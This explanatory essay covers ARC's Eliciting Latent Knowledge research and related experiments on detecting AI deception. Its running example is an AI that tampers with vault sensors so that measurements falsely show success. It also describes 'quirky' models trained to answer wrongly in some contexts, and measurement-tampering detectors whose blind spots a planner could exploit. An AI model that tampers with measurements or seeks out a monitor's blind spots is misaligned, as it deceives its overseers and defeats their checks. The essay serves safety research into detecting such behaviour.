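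ARC's tentative repair uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both readings look normal if a defence keeps the diamond in place, but also if a thief tampers with both sensors. To distinguish these cases, the method looks for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but for as little as possible of the agreement between them. In training, the readings agree because the diamond is there, so every candidate explanation has to include that link. After a successful defence, the same link explains the agreement in the new case. After tampering, an explanation can include the thief's effect on each sensor but leave out the connection between the two effects. The agreement is then unexplained, and the method flags the case.

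David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, explained his doubts about the programme in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) and two further posts, which ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the objections. He describes a later repair that relies on tampering being fragile. If half the actions in a tampering plan are left out, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal, whereas leaving out half of an honest plan may let the thief get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree.

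Matolcsi gives two counterexamples. In one, the thief also attacks the cameras and an honest AI defends them. Leaving out half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras undefended, so the pictures disagree and the method flags an honest plan. ARC accepted this as a weakness and had no solution. In the other, the AI builds a second robot to do the tampering. If half of the AI's actions are left out, the robot is never built, so the pictures don't disagree. ARC hoped to deal with this by leaving out parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. Matolcsi recalls in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that he could not tell outsiders what that meant when they asked.

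The new approach soon needed patches too, and the counterexamples to those patches were quite ordinary. A thief who attacks a camera, for example, is no stranger than the thieves in ARC's original story. This fits the worst-case reading, since ARC had started a new line of repairs. But the new proposals may also just have been too vague for a breaker to need an exotic counterexample.

### Prime numbers and their impostors

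Anomaly detection cannot work if two mechanisms differ but no practical method can tell them apart. In late 2022 Christiano looked for an example of this, and the best one he found came from number theory.

Fermat's test checks whether a number *n* is prime. It picks a random whole number *a* smaller than *n*, divides *a*^*n* by *n*, and passes *n* if the remainder is *a*. Primes always pass, and most other numbers soon fail when the test is repeated. But 561 passes for every *a*, even though it equals 3 × 11 × 17. If *p* is a prime that does not divide *a*, then *a*^(*p* − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For 3, 11 and 17, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So *a*^560 also leaves a remainder of 1, and *a*^561 leaves the same remainder as *a*. If *p* does divide *a*, both remainders are zero. Since *a*^561 and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by each of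 the three primes, they also do when divided by 561.

Composite numbers that pass in this way are called Carmichael numbers. They are rare, and they pass because of a coincidence of divisibility.

In an analogy from number theory, a predictor has learned Fermat's test and nothing better. People notice that some numbers pass and explain this with the idea of a prime. They then have an AI search for a number that passes and has a property rare among primes. If they ask for a multiple of 3 greater than 3, no prime qualifies, so the AI can only find a composite number that passes for every *a*, called a Carmichael number. The smallest is 561. Passing the test corresponds to the camera showing a diamond in the vault, being prime corresponds to the diamond being there, and being a Carmichael number corresponds to tampering.

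In most of the earlier counterexamples, a direct translator existed but training failed to choose it. Here, gradient descent may be unable to find one, in which case penalties that favour it would not help. Christiano thought a case like this would defeat all the approaches in the 2021 report. He thought inspecting the predictor's internals would not help either, because no efficient procedure would separate the two mechanisms, however well people understood them.

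The prime number example does not go that far, because better tests than Fermat's exist. When *n* is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by *n* are 1 and *n* − 1. Dividing 2^280 by 561 leaves 1, but dividing its square root, 2^140, leaves 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is another square root of 1, so 561 cannot be prime. Christiano had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method could distinguish. He worried that a system might learn the weaker test with no automatic way to get from it to a stronger one. People knew Fermat's test long before they found these stronger tests in the 1970s.

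It is also unclear whether such a case would count as a failure of ELK, because a predictor that cannot distinguish tampering from safety does not seem to know that its answer is wrong. An AI could still disempower people without knowing it, however. Christiano found the situation extremely weird but was reluctant to exclude it while the concept of knowledge remained so vague.

He guessed a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. He gave little weight to the lack of counterexamples because the claim covers every possible computation. If the claim is false, he thought, any solution will have to rely on some other fact about tampering, such as that it is hard to do by accident.

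This example is probably the closest ARC has come to the simple hard case it hoped to find in 2021. It matters because it is short, does not depend on an enormous predictor, and threatens many strategies for the same reason, not because the situation is strange. If someone found a version without an efficient test and showed that a predictor could be in that position while still knowing what it was doing, that would be strong evidence against a worst-case solution. Nobody has done either. For now, the example has helped researchers understand what a solution would need, but it has not shown whether one is near.

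### Explaining everything a network does

ARC's plan requires that explanations exist and are short enough to find. Matolcsi calls the *no-coincidence principle* the cornerstone of the plan. This is the idea that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation not much longer than the statement itself. He finds the principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible.

In 2025 ARC stated a version about circuits that is precise enough to prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, which take 3*n* bits as input and give a different 3*n*-bit output for each input. There are 2^(2*n*) inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the outputs behaved like random strings, each would have a 1 in 2^*n* chance of also ending in *n* zeros, so about 2^*n* of these inputs would have such an output. For *n* = 10 that is about a thousand, and the chance of there being none would be around *e*^(−1,024),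 so a circuit with none looks like an enormous coincidence.

The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is an efficient checker which, for every circuit with the surprising property of having no match, accepts at least one reasonably short explanation. This is a worst-case requirement. The checker must also reject every explanation for 99 per cent of random circuits, which is an average-case requirement. Even if the conjecture is true, finding the explanations for circuits without a match could take far too much computation.

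Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and studying its weights won't explain those events. ARC would have to accept such facts as given. But if it also accepted "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it would miss the danger it was looking for. ARC also couldn't explain everything that does have an explanation. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. A method that rewards deeper explanations might waste its computation rediscovering gravity and never reach the facts that reveal deception.

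In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied under Matolcsi's post that ARC's position had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. For example, it wants to be able to work out from a chess program's weights how much losing a queen lowers the program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing a similar amount of chess. ARC takes only facts about outside data as given, and it prefers the simplest set of such facts from which the model's performance follows. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" would be a poor choice because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

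The reply also changed what an explanation is for. ARC used to imagine finding a separate argument for each question. It now wants a single explanation, with about as many parameters as the network, that helps answer typical questions about the network. An estimator with a computing budget *m* takes this explanation and a question, and its answers should improve as *m* grows. The estimator handles the unimportant details, so the explanation does not have to list them.

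The repaired ELK strategies usually added something to deal with the latest counterexample. Here ARC instead removed an exception and made a bolder claim, as the reply acknowledges. A single well-defined computation that resists explanation would now count against that claim, so ARC should find out sooner if its approach is wrong.

### Worst cases and average cases

ARC still wants methods that work in the worst case, but much of its current research concerns average cases. Mike Winer of ARC describes this research in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), where he speaks only for himself.

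The aim is to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic without waiting for it to happen. If it happens on one input in a million, ten thousand random tests will miss it 99 per cent of the time. ARC therefore wants *mechanistic* estimators, which work from the network's weights and never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Its *matching sampling principle* is that for any type of network and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as random testing, on average over random networks of that type.

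ARC has an estimator of this kind for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates the mean, variance and finer statistics of each layer from those of the layer before. Averaged over random weights, it takes less computation to estimate the network's average output to a given accuracy than running the network on samples does. The builder–breaker game produced no comparable algorithm that anyone could run and measure against a rival. But a network with random weights contains no information about diamonds, so the result by itself is little evidence about ELK.

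ARC hopes to get from random networks to trained ones by describing a trained network's structure so fully that the network looks like a typical member of a more specialised family of networks. This would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one. Winer says that many of these ideas are half-baked, that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

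Obfuscation, a counterexample that broke several contest entries, has shaped this plan. Scrambled weights could defeat any analysis of a finished network, so ARC plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears. Using an old counterexample to design a new approach is a better sign of learning than inventing another strange one.

Anomaly detection has become an optional part of the programme. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture and that he cannot begin to say how it would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Progress has fallen well short of a second forecast, made in late 2022. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three steps: defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether they apply to a new case. Christiano expected significant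 progress on defining and checking within six months. More than three years later, the checking step gets little attention. Matolcsi reported in 2025 that ARC had also set aside its search for a formal language for all heuristic arguments, to concentrate on what is needed for neural networks.

However, one researcher wrote on ARC's site that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since 2022. Both accounts can be right, because ARC may have advanced quickly on estimation but made little progress on eliciting latent knowledge.

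Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes the programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks very likely. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it, which he thinks less than 50 per cent likely. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His earlier 50 per cent was for the existence of a worst-case solution to ELK, with no deadline, so the 10 per cent is not a fall from it.

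In the discussion below his post, Christiano adds that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to the standard it wants, and that it is prepared to abandon any method that scales worse than training. If the programme fails, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months, whereas the builder–breaker game had no comparable deadline.

### Experiments on trained networks

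Other researchers have tested ways of eliciting knowledge on real networks. *Contrast-consistent search*, a method from 2022, uses a simple consistency check. It turns a question into two opposite statements and looks for a way of reading a language model's activations that assigns them probabilities *p* and *q*. It minimises

(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)²,

which is zero when one statement gets a probability of 1 and the other gets 0. The method needs no labelled answers. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, it did 4 per cent better across ten datasets than asking the models directly. That is a modest gain, and the check has the weakness that ARC would expect. Someone who is sure that the diamond is safe gives "safe" a probability of 1 and "not safe" a probability of 0, so a reading of that person's beliefs also gets a perfect score, even if the diamond is gone.

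In 2023 EleutherAI, a research group, trained "quirky" language models to give systematically wrong answers in some contexts. According to its *MAD research update*, the models answered as accurately as they could when a prompt began with "Alice:" and used an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". Researchers could check whether a model giving Bob's answer still represented the correct one internally. Longterm Wiki reports that they recovered 89 per cent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, which means that much of the knowledge was still accessible.

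They also tried to detect when a model was answering like Bob. By the same account, their detector had an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random anomalous case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

A score of 0.95 would not be enough to guard a vault. A detector with that score might catch 88 per cent of anomalies while wrongly flagging 12 per cent of normal cases. If 100 out of a million plans involved tampering, it would catch 88 of them and raise about 120,000 false alarms. A planner that searched for plans that look good might also favour the 12 that the detector missed.

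Also in 2023, researchers at Redwood Research built four text datasets for detecting *measurement tampering*, in which every measurement indicates a good outcome that may not have happened. This is a small-scale version of the SmartVault problem. Their methods did better than simple baselines on most of the datasets but left room for improvement.

EleutherAI later tested whether looking at a model's mechanisms helps detect anomalies. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* describes detectors based on attribution patching, a technique that estimates how much each internal component contributes to a model's output. None of them consistently did better than methods that used only the model's activations. Detectors worked better on whole batches of cases than on single ones, which helps little if one tampered plan is enough to lose the diamond. The results show no practical advantage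 from using mechanisms so far, but they do not refute ARC's idea, because attribution patching is a rough substitute for a full explanation.

The most recent of these experiments, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), trained detectors to flag test cases that differed substantially from the training environment, using many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors did this very well on some tasks, but none worked well across all models and tasks. The paper concludes that the methods may be suitable for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

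Researchers produced these failures without contrived scenarios. They trained language models to make a particular kind of mistake and found that detectors which worked on one task did badly on another. These detectors are not the penalties from the 2021 report, so the results don't measure how often those penalties would fail. But they are a reason not to assume that only strange failures remain because the theoretical counterexamples have become strange.

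Good results would also have been limited evidence, because researchers need to know the right answers to score a method, and ELK is about cases where nobody does. They can hide the answers from the method, but they cannot easily test for knowledge that people lack. ARC made a similar point in 2022, when Christiano wrote that existing models pose hard problems of anomaly detection but not hard instances of ELK. He saw very little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator in the toy worlds he proposed for experiments, so he expected ordinary training to be enough.

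Experiments can change how likely we think failures are in the networks that developers build, but they don't settle the worst-case question. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the practical risk at a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will fail before AI is broadly superhuman.
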